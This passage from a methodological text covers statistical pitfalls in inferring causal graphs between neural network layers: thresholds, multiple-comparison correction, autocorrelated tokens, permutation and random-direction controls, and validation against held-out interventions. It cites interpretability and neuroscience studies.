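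*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows how raw units can mislead. Wu and colleagues pushed activations toward concepts such as Paris and measured how much more likely the related words became. With the same raw coefficient in every model, the effect seemed to grow with model size across the Qwen3 series, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the push was 12% to 27% of the activation's length, depending on the model. When they set the push as a fraction of that length and chose the layer and strength using a separate set of concepts, they found no significant trend, though a moderate one remains possible. Correcting the outcome measure or the choice of layer and strength also removed the trend, so units were only part of the problem.

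The minimum effect size depends on what the graph is for, and no statistical rule sets it. If the minimum is 0.1 standard deviations, the researcher can draw an arrow when the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 0.1, omit it when the whole interval lies below 0.1, and otherwise mark the pair as undecided. An estimate of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.03 has an interval from 0.09 to 0.21, so the pair is undecided even though the estimate is five standard errors from zero.

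### Thousands of tests

Twelve layers form 132 ordered pairs. With five components per layer and three lags, there are $132 \times 25 \times 3 = 9{,}900$ possible links to test. If no influence exists, about 495 of them will still be significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false link below 5%. With 1,000 samples, this raises the cut-off from 0.062 to about 0.144, so the test misses many weaker links.

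As a compromise, the researcher can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false links among those that pass. In the usual Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and keeps the first $k$ links. If 200 of the 9,900 links pass, the p-value cut-off is about 0.001, so at most about 10 of the 200 are expected to be false.

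| Rule | Cut-off, 1,000 samples | Cut-off, a million samples | Expected false links | Chance of finding a true correlation of 0.1 with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for each test | 0.062 | 0.0020 | 495 | 89% |
| False discovery rate of 5%, if 200 links pass | 0.104 | 0.0033 | 10 | 45% |
| Bonferroni | 0.144 | 0.0046 | 0.05 | 8% |

With a million samples, even the Bonferroni cut-off is tiny, so a correction for many tests does not replace a minimum effect size.

 

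Correcting for multiple comparisons can also make individually significant results non-significant. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the 95% intervals for steering in both directions excluded zero at one steering strength, but after a Holm correction (a stepwise version of Bonferroni) both p-values were 0.0549, above the 0.05 threshold.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem on a BERT language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The BERT experiment ran 300 film reviews through the model, reduced each layer to principal components, and tested every component for correlation with whether the review was positive. Several components passed the uncorrected 5% test. These correlations were weak and,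 according to the paper, probably would not survive a correction.

For a layer graph, it is better to correct across pairs of layers than across individual links. The researcher can combine each pair's coefficients into one statistic, as described earlier, and correct for 132 tests. Without this step, each pair has 75 tests, 25 for each of three lags. If one passing test is enough for an arrow and the tests are independent, a pair with no influence gets an arrow with probability $1 - 0.95^{75} \approx 98\%$, so the uncorrected graph has nearly all 132 possible arrows. Controlling the false discovery rate among links does not control it among arrows, because ten false links can belong to ten different pairs and produce ten false arrows.

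The best significance level varies between datasets, even after correction for multiple comparisons. Van Esch, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian method for inference of effective connectivity in brain networks*, ran Granger tests on simulated networks at levels from 0.005 to 0.95, all with false discovery rate correction. The best level differed between recordings of 50, 300 and 2,000 steps. Increasing the number of nodes from six to twelve raised the false positive rate at every level and lowered the true positive rate at almost every level.

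### Neighbouring tokens are not independent samples

All these cut-offs assume independent samples, but activations at neighbouring tokens tend to be similar. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, use an effective sample size to account for this. For two long series of $n$ steps, it is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{u \ge 1} \rho_x(u)\,\rho_y(u)}$$

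where $\rho_x(u)$ is the correlation of $x$ with itself $u$ steps later. If this correlation is $0.9^u$ for both series, the denominator is about 9.5, so 1,000 tokens are worth about 105 independent samples. The correct 5% cut-off is then 0.19 instead of 0.062, and with the uncorrected cut-off, about half of all unrelated pairs pass.

Adding more tokens does not remove the excess false positives from a plain correlation test, because the effective sample size stays the same fraction of the total. A Granger test does better in long recordings because it includes the target's own past, but in one of Cliff and colleagues' simulations the excess took around 100,000 steps to disappear. On pairs of unrelated brain recordings, standard tests at the 5% level found a link in more than 80% of cases with mutual information and more than 65% with Granger causality.

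Random perturbations avoid much of this problem. If the researcher draws fresh noise at every token, $\rho_x(u)$ is zero, so the sum is zero and every token counts as a full sample. This applies to regressions on the known noise, but not to tests that compare recorded activations with one another. A cautious choice for those tests is to treat each text, rather than each token, as one sample.

### Shuffled and shifted data

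Instead of relying on a formula, the researcher can measure what the procedure returns when there is no influence:

1. Break the connection between the source and the target, but leave each one's own structure intact.
2. Repeat the estimate on the altered data.
3. Do this $B$ times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real estimate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as $(1 + \text{count})/(B + 1)$.

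The simplest way to break the connection between two series is to shuffle the tokens of one, but this also destroys the similarity between neighbouring tokens, which makes the cut-off too low. Shifting one series by a large random number of tokens preserves that similarity. In a perturbation experiment, the researcher can instead reassign the added noise among the runs. Every assignment was equally likely because the noise was drawn at random, so the test is valid even if the responses are not normally distributed. These methods suit total effects but not direct ones. Shuffling layer A to test its direct effect on C would also break A's connection to B, so the test would no longer hold B's role fixed.

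With $B$ repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.01 for 100 repetitions. A Bonferroni correction for 9,900 tests at the 5% level would need about 198,000 repetitions. Recording only the largest standardized estimate in each altered dataset requires far fewer. An estimate from the real data is significant after correction for all the tests if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. This method needs at least 19 repetitions, and a few hundred give a steadier cut-off.

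Another option is to rerun the analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this for classifiers that predict sentiment from the layers of BERT. The classifiers did much better than chance on every layer of the trained model, but on no layer did their results differ significantly from those on 100 randomized versions. A random network still passes a perturbation from one layer to the next, so in a layer graph this comparison shows whether training strengthened an influence, not whether the influence exists.

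### Random directions of the same size

The response to a perturbation along a chosen direction may be due only to the perturbation's size. Perturbations of the same size in random directions test this. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), perturbing layer 18 of a Qwen model along a learned direction raised the Chinese share of its output to 0.994, while perturbations of the same size in random directions gave a share of 0.027.

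Random directions can be too weak a baseline. Replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction had appeared to disrupt GPT-2 far more than a random perturbation of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that this is partly because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They generated random vectors with the same covariance as real activations and perturbed activations along the difference between two of these vectors. This had a stronger effect than the earlier random perturbations, generally close to that of the reconstruction errors, though the match varied by layer.

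One random direction is also too few to set the threshold. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the single random control lowered the rate of outputs in a category labelled "social" by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The learned direction had much larger effects, but a weaker learned direction could have looked important or useless depending on which random direction the researchers drew.

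### Arrows that cannot exist

In one forward pass through a twelve-layer transformer, 66 of the 132 ordered pairs of layers run from a later layer to an earlier one, and perturbing the later layer cannot affect the earlier one. The researcher should still estimate these effects as negative controls, because their true value is known to be zero.

In paired runs, backward estimates, meaning the estimated effects of later layers on earlier ones, should be exactly zero. If perturbing layer 9 changes layer 4, something is wrong with the experiment. The two runs may have used different text, or the code may have changed the wrong layer. In unpaired runs, the backward estimates scatter around zero, and their spread shows how large an estimate can get by chance. If 10 of the 66 backward pairs pass a test at the 5% level, the cut-off is too low, because only about three should pass by chance.

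Backward pairs are imperfect controls because their targets are mostly early layers, which often vary less than late ones, so their errors may be smaller. Standardizing the estimates helps. So does adding a control based on token order, since noise added to layer 4 at token 50 cannot affect layer 9 at token 49. This control has the same source and target layers as the forward arrow under test. It also works in recurrent networks, where backward arrows can be real, because noise still cannot affect earlier steps.

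The controls apply only to responses to known perturbations. In ordinary forward passes, layer 9 can predict layer 4 very well because layer 9 is computed partly from layer 4, so a nonzero coefficient for that prediction does not indicate a fault.

### Stability under resampling

A link that appears in only some subsets of the data is a poor candidate for an arrow. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned this idea into a rule with an error bound. The researcher repeatedly draws half of the samples at random, selects links from each half, and keeps those selected in more than a share $\pi$ of the draws. If each draw selects $q$ of $p$ possible links on average, the expected number of false links is at most

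$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

for $\pi$ above one half. With 9,900 possible links, 100 selected per draw and $\pi = 0.9$, the bound is 1.3. If each draw selects 500, it rises to 32. The frequency cut-off therefore means little without a limit on the links per draw, and the 70% bootstrap rule described earlier has no such bound.

The bound assumes that all false links are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful for layers, since neighbouring layers resemble each other more than distant ones. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids this assumption by using both halves of each split and limiting the number of accepted links that the underlying method would rarely select. This guarantee is weaker because it doesn't cover false links that are selected often, such as the arrow from B to C in the variant network, which would appear in practically every half of a large dataset.

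Stability also indicates how far to trust a whole graph. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits, the parts of a network that a method selects as responsible for a task, by their Jaccard index. This is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two graphs with 20 edges each, 15 of them shared, score $15/25 = 0.6$. The score should be compared with a baseline, because dense graphs overlap whatever their quality. Any two graphs that each contain 120 of the 132 possible directed edges score at least 0.82, while two random graphs with 20 edges each score about 0.08.

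### Choosing the number of arrows by prediction error

An information criterion adds a penalty for each arrow to a measure of prediction error, then selects the graph with the lowest total. Redden, Wang and Li (2026), in *Causal-INSIGHT*, use one to extract a lagged graph from a trained time series predictor. They set one input variable to an extreme value at a single step and record how the predictions for every variable change. The largest change gives the strength of a link, and its timing gives the lag. They then rank the links, keep the strongest $m$, and score the resulting graph with a criterion they call Qbic:

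$$\text{Qbic} = \sum_j \left[ n \ln(\text{MSE}_j) + \lambda\, k_j \ln n \right]$$

$\text{MSE}_j$ is the mean squared error for variable $j$ when the predictor uses only the $k_j$ variables with arrows into $j$, and $n$ is the number of predicted steps. The method fixes $\lambda$ at 0.4 and increases $m$ until the score reaches its first stable minimum.

In the example network with 1,000 steps, layer C's part of the score is as follows:

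| Arrows into $c$ | Mean squared error | Error term | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From $a_2$ | 0.84 | −174.4 | 2.8 | −171.6 |
| From $b$ | 0.75 | −287.7 | 2.8 | −284.9 |
| From both | 0.75 | −287.7 | 5.5 | −282.2 |

The lowest total correctly selects $b$ alone.

Redden and colleagues tested the rule on 28 simulated brain-imaging datasets with known graphs. The thresholds it chose averaged 91% of the best F1 score, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that are drawn. When they randomly permuted the measured responses before building the graphs, the results worsened greatly on the larger datasets but only slightly on the small ones. A good score on a small graph is therefore weak evidence that the measured responses are informative.

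The method has not been shown to work on layers, since it perturbs the inputs of a predictor. It also keeps only one direction for each pair of variables, which suits a single forward pass but not a recurrent network with feedback. The penalty is mild. In an ordinary regression with 1,000 samples, about 10% of useless predictors would pass at $\lambda = 0.4$, compared with less than 1% at the standard value, $\lambda = 1$. Redden and colleagues do not refit their predictor for each graph, so these rates do not apply directly to their method. But for any fixed $\lambda$, the improvement needed to justify an arrow shrinks as the number of samples grows, so the criterion does not set a minimum effect size.

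### Reporting a range of cut-offs

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that a circuit depends on the selection rule as well as the model, and that researchers seldom report how uncertain the circuit is. A layer graph has the same problem. For example, He and Toyoizumi's rule of keeping entries above the median retains half of all possible links, whether the true number is large or zero.

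Reporting the graph at many cut-offs is more informative than reporting it at one. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) ranks all edges by estimated importance and gives results for every number of edges kept. For a layer graph, the researcher could list the number of forward and backward arrows at each cut-off, along with the overlap between resampled graphs. In the example network, the graph of direct effects is the same at every cut-off between 0 and 0.5, apart from estimation error. If a real graph changes with every small step of the cut-off, individual arrows with strengths near the cut-off deserve little confidence.

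If a study needs a single graph, the researcher must choose the cut-off without looking at the held-out interventions. Otherwise they will tend to pick a value that suits those interventions, and the graph will seem to predict new ones better than it does. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they selected single neurons by how well each one distinguished a concept. The separation was about 6 standard deviations on the data used for selection but about 2 on new data.

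In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose the strongest steering that kept the loss on three capability benchmarks within a limit, for seven behaviours in four models, then tested these settings on new data without adjusting them. The steering effects carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But only 37.5% of the settings chosen under a limit of one percentage point still had a reliable effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points. These failures would have been much harder to see if Raj had also used the new data to choose the settings.

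A layer graph needs the same separation, with one set of perturbations to estimate the influences, another to choose the cut-off, and a third held out until the graph is final.

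## Checking the estimated graph against interventions

An arrow from layer 4 to layer 9 implies that changing layer 4 will change layer 9 by a certain amount. The researcher can check this by changing layer 4 and measuring the change in layer 9, provided that the same perturbation was not used to estimate the arrow.

### A test protocol

1. Before estimating anything, set aside some inputs, some layers and some kinds of perturbation.
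2. Estimate the graph and choose the cut-off with the remaining data.
3. For each planned test, calculate every layer's response from the graph and save the predictions.
4. Run the perturbation, along with an unperturbed run on the same input, and record the actual responses.
5. Compare the two.

Setting aside a layer means recording it but not perturbing it until the test. Each kind of held-out data exposes a different fault:

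| Held out | Likely cause if predictions fail |
|---|---|
| New noise on the same inputs | Too few runs in the estimate |
| New inputs | Effects that vary with the input |
| Another kind or size of perturbation | Curved responses, or directions that the noise rarely reached |
| Perturbations of a layer that the estimate left alone | False arrows out of that layer |

The test in the last row matters most for interpreting the graph causally. A false arrow can pass the other tests because the correlation that produced it is still present in the new data.

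If the graph is linear, the predicted responses follow from its direct effects:

$$\hat r(t) = \sum_{\tau} A_\tau\, \hat r(t-\tau) + \delta(t)$$

Here $\delta(t)$ is the perturbation, and $A_\tau$ holds the direct effects at lag $\tau$, with effects below the cut-off set to zero. In the original example network, changing $b$ from 0.5 to −1.5 should lower $c$ by 1 one step later. Raising $a_2$ by 1 should raise $b$ by 0.8 and then $c$ by 0.4, even though the graph has no arrow from A to C.

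When the graph uses principal components, the researcher should convert the predicted response back to the full activation space before comparing it with the measured response. If the retained components hold only 60% of the squared response, a perfect prediction of those components still misses the other 40%, which a score based on the components alone would leave out.

### Scores

Suppose an estimate for the original network gives strengths of 0.75 for A to B, 0.45 for B to C, 0.12 for A to C, and less than 0.1 for the three backward pairs. With a cut-off of 0.1, the scores are as follows:

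| Score | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the graph's arrows that are correct | 2 of 3 |
| Recall | Share of the correct arrows that the graph contains | 2 of 2 |
| Area under the ROC curve | Probability that a random real influence has a higher estimated strength than a random absent one | 1 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the ranks of the estimated and the measured strengths | 1 for the three forward pairs |
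| Response error | Squared error of the predicted responses, divided by the squared size of the actual ones | 0.01 for a push on $b$ |

Precision and recall depend on the cut-off. They also require a yes-or-no answer from each test, so the researcher must choose a minimum effect size beforehand. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the share of absent arrows that the graph wrongly includes, at every cut-off. An area under the curve of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

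The area under the ROC curve can be misleadingly high when real arrows are rare. Suppose a network has 31 real arrows among 496 candidates, and every real arrow ranks above 90% of the absent ones. The area is then 0.9, but about 46 absent arrows rank above the real ones. A cut-off low enough to keep all 31 real arrows also keeps those 46, so its precision is only about 40%.

The area under the precision–recall curve shows this problem better. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) trained transformers to forecast time series and inferred a graph from how strongly each forecast depended on each past value. On an air-quality benchmark, the transformer and a rival method, LCCM, had almost the same area under the ROC curve (0.87 and 0.86), but LCCM had a much larger area under the precision–recall curve (0.93, against 0.70 for the transformer). PCMCI had an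 ROC area of 0.53 on the same data, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Response error is the only score in the table that tests the size of the effects. For recorded responses $r_i$ and predictions $\hat r_i$, it is

$$E = \frac{\sum_i \lVert r_i - \hat r_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2}$$

An error of 0 means the predictions are perfect, while 1 is as bad as predicting no response. The graph's predictions should also beat a simple baseline, such as the average response to earlier perturbations of the same layer. If the true responses are all zero, the formula's denominator is zero, and the researcher can replace it with the target's ordinary variance.

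### Why a total effect cannot check a direct arrow

Perturbing a layer also changes the layers it affects indirectly, so a list of which layers respond to each perturbation can't serve as the list of correct direct arrows. In the original network, A affects C only through B, but the perturbations give A to B, B to C and A to C. Scored against that list, the correct graph has a recall of two thirds, and a graph with a false direct arrow from A to C gets a perfect score.

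The error grows with depth. A chain of 32 layers, each acting only on the next, has 31 direct arrows but can have 496 total effects, in which case the correct graph would have a recall of 6%. Cancellation causes the opposite error. In the earlier example where two paths from A to C cancel exactly, the real direct arrow from A to C counts as false.

One remedy is to calculate the total effects that the graph implies, using the equation above, and compare those with the measured total effects. The other is to measure the direct effects:

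1. Run the network normally and store every activation.
2. Run it again with the source layer perturbed.
3. In the second run, overwrite each layer between the source and the target with its stored activation.
4. Record how far the target differs from its stored activation.

In the original network, this again gives a direct effect of zero from $a_2$ to $c$. In the variant, where A acts on C directly, raising $a_2$ by 1 raises $c$ by 0.5.

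A transformer allows a shortcut. Let $u_k$ be the vector that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. The input to layer $l$ is then the embedding plus all the earlier $u_k$. If the other layers' contributions stay fixed, changing $u_s$ by $\delta$ changes the input to layer $l$ by exactly $\delta$. The researcher therefore has to recompute only layer $l$:

$$\text{direct effect} = g_l(h_l + \delta) - g_l(h_l)$$

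where $h_l$ is the normal input to layer $l$ and $g_l$ is the function that turns this input into the layer's contribution.

The formula does not depend on which layer is perturbed, so adding the same vector to the output of layer 2 or layer 20 has the same direct effect on layer 30. Direct arrows into layer 30 can therefore differ in strength only because the earlier layers write vectors of different sizes and directions. A researcher can use this to check the estimated graph, because identical noise in each source layer should produce equal direct effects on layer 30, apart from sampling error.

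### Removing a layer from one place or from everywhere

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of effect in five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using school-level maths problems. They removed a source layer in four ways:

| What they removed | Where they measured the change | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|
| The layer, throughout the run | All later layers | Total |
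| The layer, only while the model processed the prompt | Later layers, while the model wrote its answer | Total, carried over from the prompt |
| The layer's contribution to one later layer's input | That later layer, at all positions | Direct |
| The same contribution | That later layer, at generated positions only | Direct |

The second design tests influence with a lag of at least one token. The source layer works normally again while the model generates text, so its earlier removal can have an effect only through attention to the altered prompt positions or through changes in the generated text.

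For a source $s$ and a later layer $l$, their measure of disturbance is

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert u_l - \tilde u_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}$$

where $\tilde u_l$ is the later layer's contribution after the removal. In all four designs, removing middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances, although the pattern was more spread out in Gemma3-12B. Zhang and colleagues report the disturbances as heat maps without numerical comparisons, so it is hard to tell how much of each total effect was direct.

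They take the result as evidence that later computation depends most on the middle layers. That may be right, but $D$ divides by the size of the later layer's contribution, not the size of the contribution they removed, so a middle layer could score highly just because it writes a longer vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show whether the content of the contribution matters.

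The result also seems to conflict with Lad and colleagues' finding that models were especially robust to changes in the middle layers. But Lad and colleagues looked at the model's top prediction, while Zhang and colleagues looked at the later layers themselves. Later layers can change a lot and still produce the same next token, especially if they partly compensate for the removal.

### Testing the false arrow from B to C

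In the variant network, A acts on both B and C, and B does not act on C. When the dimensionality reduction discards $a_2$, the estimated graph contains a false arrow from B to C with a coefficient of 0.40. Only one of three plausible tests exposes it:

| Test in the variant network | Predicted change in $c$ | Actual change in $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Find new ordinary runs in which $b$ is 1 above its average | 0.40 | 0.40 on average |
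| Raise $a_2$ by 1, which raises $b$ by 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Raise $b$ by 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

The false arrow passes the first test because that test uses new inputs but no intervention. The second test intervenes on the wrong layer. Its prediction, calculated by passing the observed change in $b$ through the false arrow, has the right sign and roughly the right size. If the noise in $a_2$ had variance 16 when the slope was estimated, the estimated slope would have been 0.60 and the prediction 0.48, which is almost exactly right.

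The third test changes $b$ directly, and $c$ does not change. In the original network, the same test raises $c$ by 0.5, as predicted, so a single pair of runs is enough to distinguish the two networks.

Deleting the arrow only partly corrects the estimated graph, which still lacks the arrows from A to B and from A to C. The failed test is a reason to look for a common cause, and keeping more components of A would recover $a_2$. Once the researcher has used the test to revise the graph, the test is no longer held out, so the revised graph needs a new held-out test.

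### Tests of groups and rankings

Published interventions often test more than a single arrow of the graph at once. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* links two features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. It then drops features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text and treats each remaining connected group as a module. When asked for the capital of China, the model gave Beijing a probability of 97%. Switching off the China module made Madrid the top answer, at 39%.

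The researchers also replaced one module with another, for instance by switching off China and amplifying Nigeria. They tested this on prompts worded differently from those used to build the graph, and counted a success when the model gave the answer that fitted the new module:

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
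| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results are strong evidence that those modules control the answer. They are weaker evidence for the correlation graph, because the researchers used ablations to help decide which modules represented which concepts. The evidence for individual arrows is weaker still, because two features that are active only on the word "China" correlate almost perfectly whether or not one acts on the other.

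Testing one arrow would mean switching off only the earlier feature and checking whether the later one weakens. Many of these arrows would probably pass because the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next, so passing would often show only that the same information persisted.

Zhang and colleagues tested a ranking of attention heads. They represented each head as a single time series, the length of its output vector at every generated token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the next step was available only from the two together, and how much from either one alone. They scored heads with more of the first kind of information as "composition-oriented" and heads with more of the second as "preservation-oriented".

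In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy on the maths problems fell fastest when the most composition-oriented heads were removed first, more slowly when heads were removed at random, and slowest when the least composition-oriented heads were removed first. A measure calculated from ordinary runs, without using these interventions, therefore predicted their results.

This supports the ranking but not the pairwise links between heads that the ranking is based on. The composition-oriented heads were also concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from a wider range of depths. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would show whether the score predicts anything that depth alone does not.

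### Slopes as a benchmark

For small perturbations, a researcher with full access to the network can calculate the correct effects from the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the rate of change of each output with respect to each input. Software can calculate the Jacobian by automatic differentiation, the technique used in training to find the slope of the loss.

Let $G_k$ be the Jacobian of layer $k$'s contribution with respect to its input. The direct effect of a small change in an earlier layer's contribution on layer $l$ is $G_l$. The total effect of a change at layer $s$ is

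$$G_l\,(I + G_{l-1}) \cdots (I + G_{s+1})$$

In each bracket, $I$ represents the part of the change that the residual stream carries past a layer, and $G_k$ represents that layer's own response. If every layer has a slope of 0.1 in one direction and ten layers lie between the source and the target, the direct effect is 0.1 and the total effect is $0.1 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 0.26$.

The Jacobian depends on the input, so comparing the estimated graph with the average Jacobian can mislead when effects change sign between inputs. In the earlier example with two modes, the average slope of $b$ on $a_2$ is 0, but the root mean square is 0.8. Reporting both shows whether an arrow is missing because the influence is weak or because it varies between inputs.

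Slopes need a separate check for larger changes. Wang and colleagues raised each input of their trained forecasters by one standard deviation and compared the effects with their gradient-based scores. They describe the two as highly correlated on both linear and nonlinear data, with closer agreement on linear data.

In the linear case, this agreement is almost guaranteed. The paper's score is the average absolute value of the product of the input and a modified slope. If the slope is $w$ and the input is standard normal, the score is about $0.80\,|w|$ and the intervention changes the output by $w$, so the score is proportional to the size of the effect. For a curved function such as $b = a_2^2$, the score with the ordinary slope is 2, but raising $a_2$ by 1 raises $b$ by only 1 on average. The nonlinear result is therefore more informative, though Wang and colleagues plot it without giving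 a coefficient.

Both measurements also describe the forecaster, not the system that produced its data. The forecaster could depend on a series that has no effect on the one it forecasts. This is less of a problem for a layer graph, because the graph describes the same network that the researcher perturbs.

### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used Jacobians to test whether models that predict well also have the right internal influences. They simulated a circuit of 36 units that controls how a larval zebrafish responds to moving patterns. Because they had the circuit's equations, they could calculate its true Jacobian. A language model then wrote and revised candidate models, and a search favoured those that best predicted the circuit's activity.

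The data covered four patterns of motion, one of them held out from training. On new recordings of the other three, the best model's error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods, but on the held-out pattern its error rose sharply. In the true circuit, a group of units in the late pretectum, a visual area, takes its input from the early pretectum. The model's Jacobian showed that the error rose because the model had largely replaced this input with influences among the late units themselves.

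Lueckmann and colleagues then gave the search a list of which connections existed, without their signs or strengths. The best resulting model had a Jacobian error more than 30 times lower, and its error in predicting how the circuit settles after a large disturbance was more than five times lower.

The experiment is a good reason to hold out a whole kind of input, since new recordings of familiar patterns did not reveal the fault. It provides less evidence about finding arrows, because the researchers supplied the connections and left the search to find their signs, strengths and nonlinear functions. A transformer's architecture allows almost every forward arrow, so supplying a list of possible connections would rule out very little.

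They also found that a wrong model can have lower prediction error than the true one. Without access to the sensory input, the true equations predicted activity worse than a simple average of past activity. The simulated activity decayed toward rest, while the real activity continued because the input kept driving it. Scoring responses in paired runs avoids this problem in a layer graph, because both runs receive the same input.

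Lansdell, Milovanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Reconfiguring motor circuits for a joint manual and BCI task*, studied a system in which part of the causal graph was known. A monkey moved a cursor through a brain–computer interface (BCI) that added up the activity of two chosen neurons, so those two neurons caused the cursor's movement. The researchers generated artificial cursor paths with different weights on the two neurons and found that a Granger causality score rose steadily with each neuron's weight.

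That is an easy test, because both candidate neurons moved the cursor. A harder test would include a third neuron that fires along with the first two but has no connection to the cursor, as $b$ varies with $c$ in the variant network.

In the recorded sessions, the difference in variability between the two neurons explained about half of the variation in how much each contributed to the cursor, as measured by the Granger score. Variability was a reasonable measure of contribution there because the interface added up the neurons' activity. Elsewhere, activity can be a very misleading measure of contribution, as with $a_1$ in the example network or the small but essential component in Hawes and Nolan's recurrent networks.

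Lansdell and colleagues compared four measures on 30 simulated neurons with known connections and a shared input. Transfer entropy had the largest area under the ROC curve, ahead of covariance and two versions of Granger causality. They caution that none of these methods can distinguish a direct connection from the effect of a hidden input.

### Measuring every effect instead

A researcher who can run these tests could also perturb every layer instead of estimating the graph. In a 32-layer model, one perturbed run shows how every later layer responds, so 31 perturbed runs measure the total effects for all 496 pairs of layers.

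The runs take less computation than 31 full passes, because each one recomputes only the layers after the perturbed one. The total is $31 + 30 + \dots + 1 = 496$ layer computations, or 15.5 passes. Measuring direct effects takes the same amount, since each pair of layers needs one layer computation.

| Measurement | Perturbations per input | Cost in full passes |
|---|---|---|
| Total effects, one perturbation per layer | 31 | 15.5 |
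| Direct effects, one perturbation per layer | 31, each tested on every later layer | 15.5 |
| Total effects, 20 directions per layer | 620 | 310 |
| Direct effects, 20 directions per layer | 620, each tested on every later layer | 310 |

Using random noise still requires many runs. A component of the last layer can depend on 620 directions in the earlier layers, and each run supplies one equation for those 620 unknowns, so the estimate needs at least 620 runs unless the researcher assumes that most of the effects are zero. The researcher can spread these runs over many inputs, but can also do this with direct measurement, by testing a different direction on each input. The objection is therefore mostly right for a transformer on fixed text.

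Separating direct from indirect influence is therefore a weak reason to infer a graph in this setting. A fitted graph could still help by predicting the effect of holding any combination of layers fixed. There are more than a billion such combinations of the 30 layers between layer 1 and layer 32. None of the five studies in this section tests these predictions, and compensation by later layers could make a linear graph unreliable when several layers change at once.

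The case is better for recurrent networks. Perturbing each of the Sokoban network's three layers separately at each of the 360 ticks in a game takes 1,080 runs. If the effects stay the same over time, a single paired run with fresh noise in every layer provides about 360 samples of each coefficient. The closest support comes from the zebrafish simulation, where the search recovered the signs and strengths of connections in a circuit whose activity carries over from step to step, but only after the researchers specified which connections existed.

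Inference is also useful when interventions are scarce. Neuroscientists can perturb only a few parts of a living brain, and a company might share recorded activations without letting outsiders change them. The case for inference is weakest when no interventions are possible, because a false arrow like the one from B to C can then pass every available test. When only a few interventions are possible, the best choice is to perturb the layers where doubtful arrows start.

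A graph is also easier to read than a full set of measurements. With one perturbation per layer, 1,000 inputs produce 496,000 effect sizes. But averaging the measured direct effects and applying a cut-off also gives a small graph. An inferred graph should therefore have to predict new interventions at least as well as this averaged graph.

In their work on self-repair, Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines that also held at doses left out of the fit. This is some evidence that a compact summary can predict new interventions. But the lines came from direct measurements, so they support simple summaries of measured effects more than they support inferring a graph.
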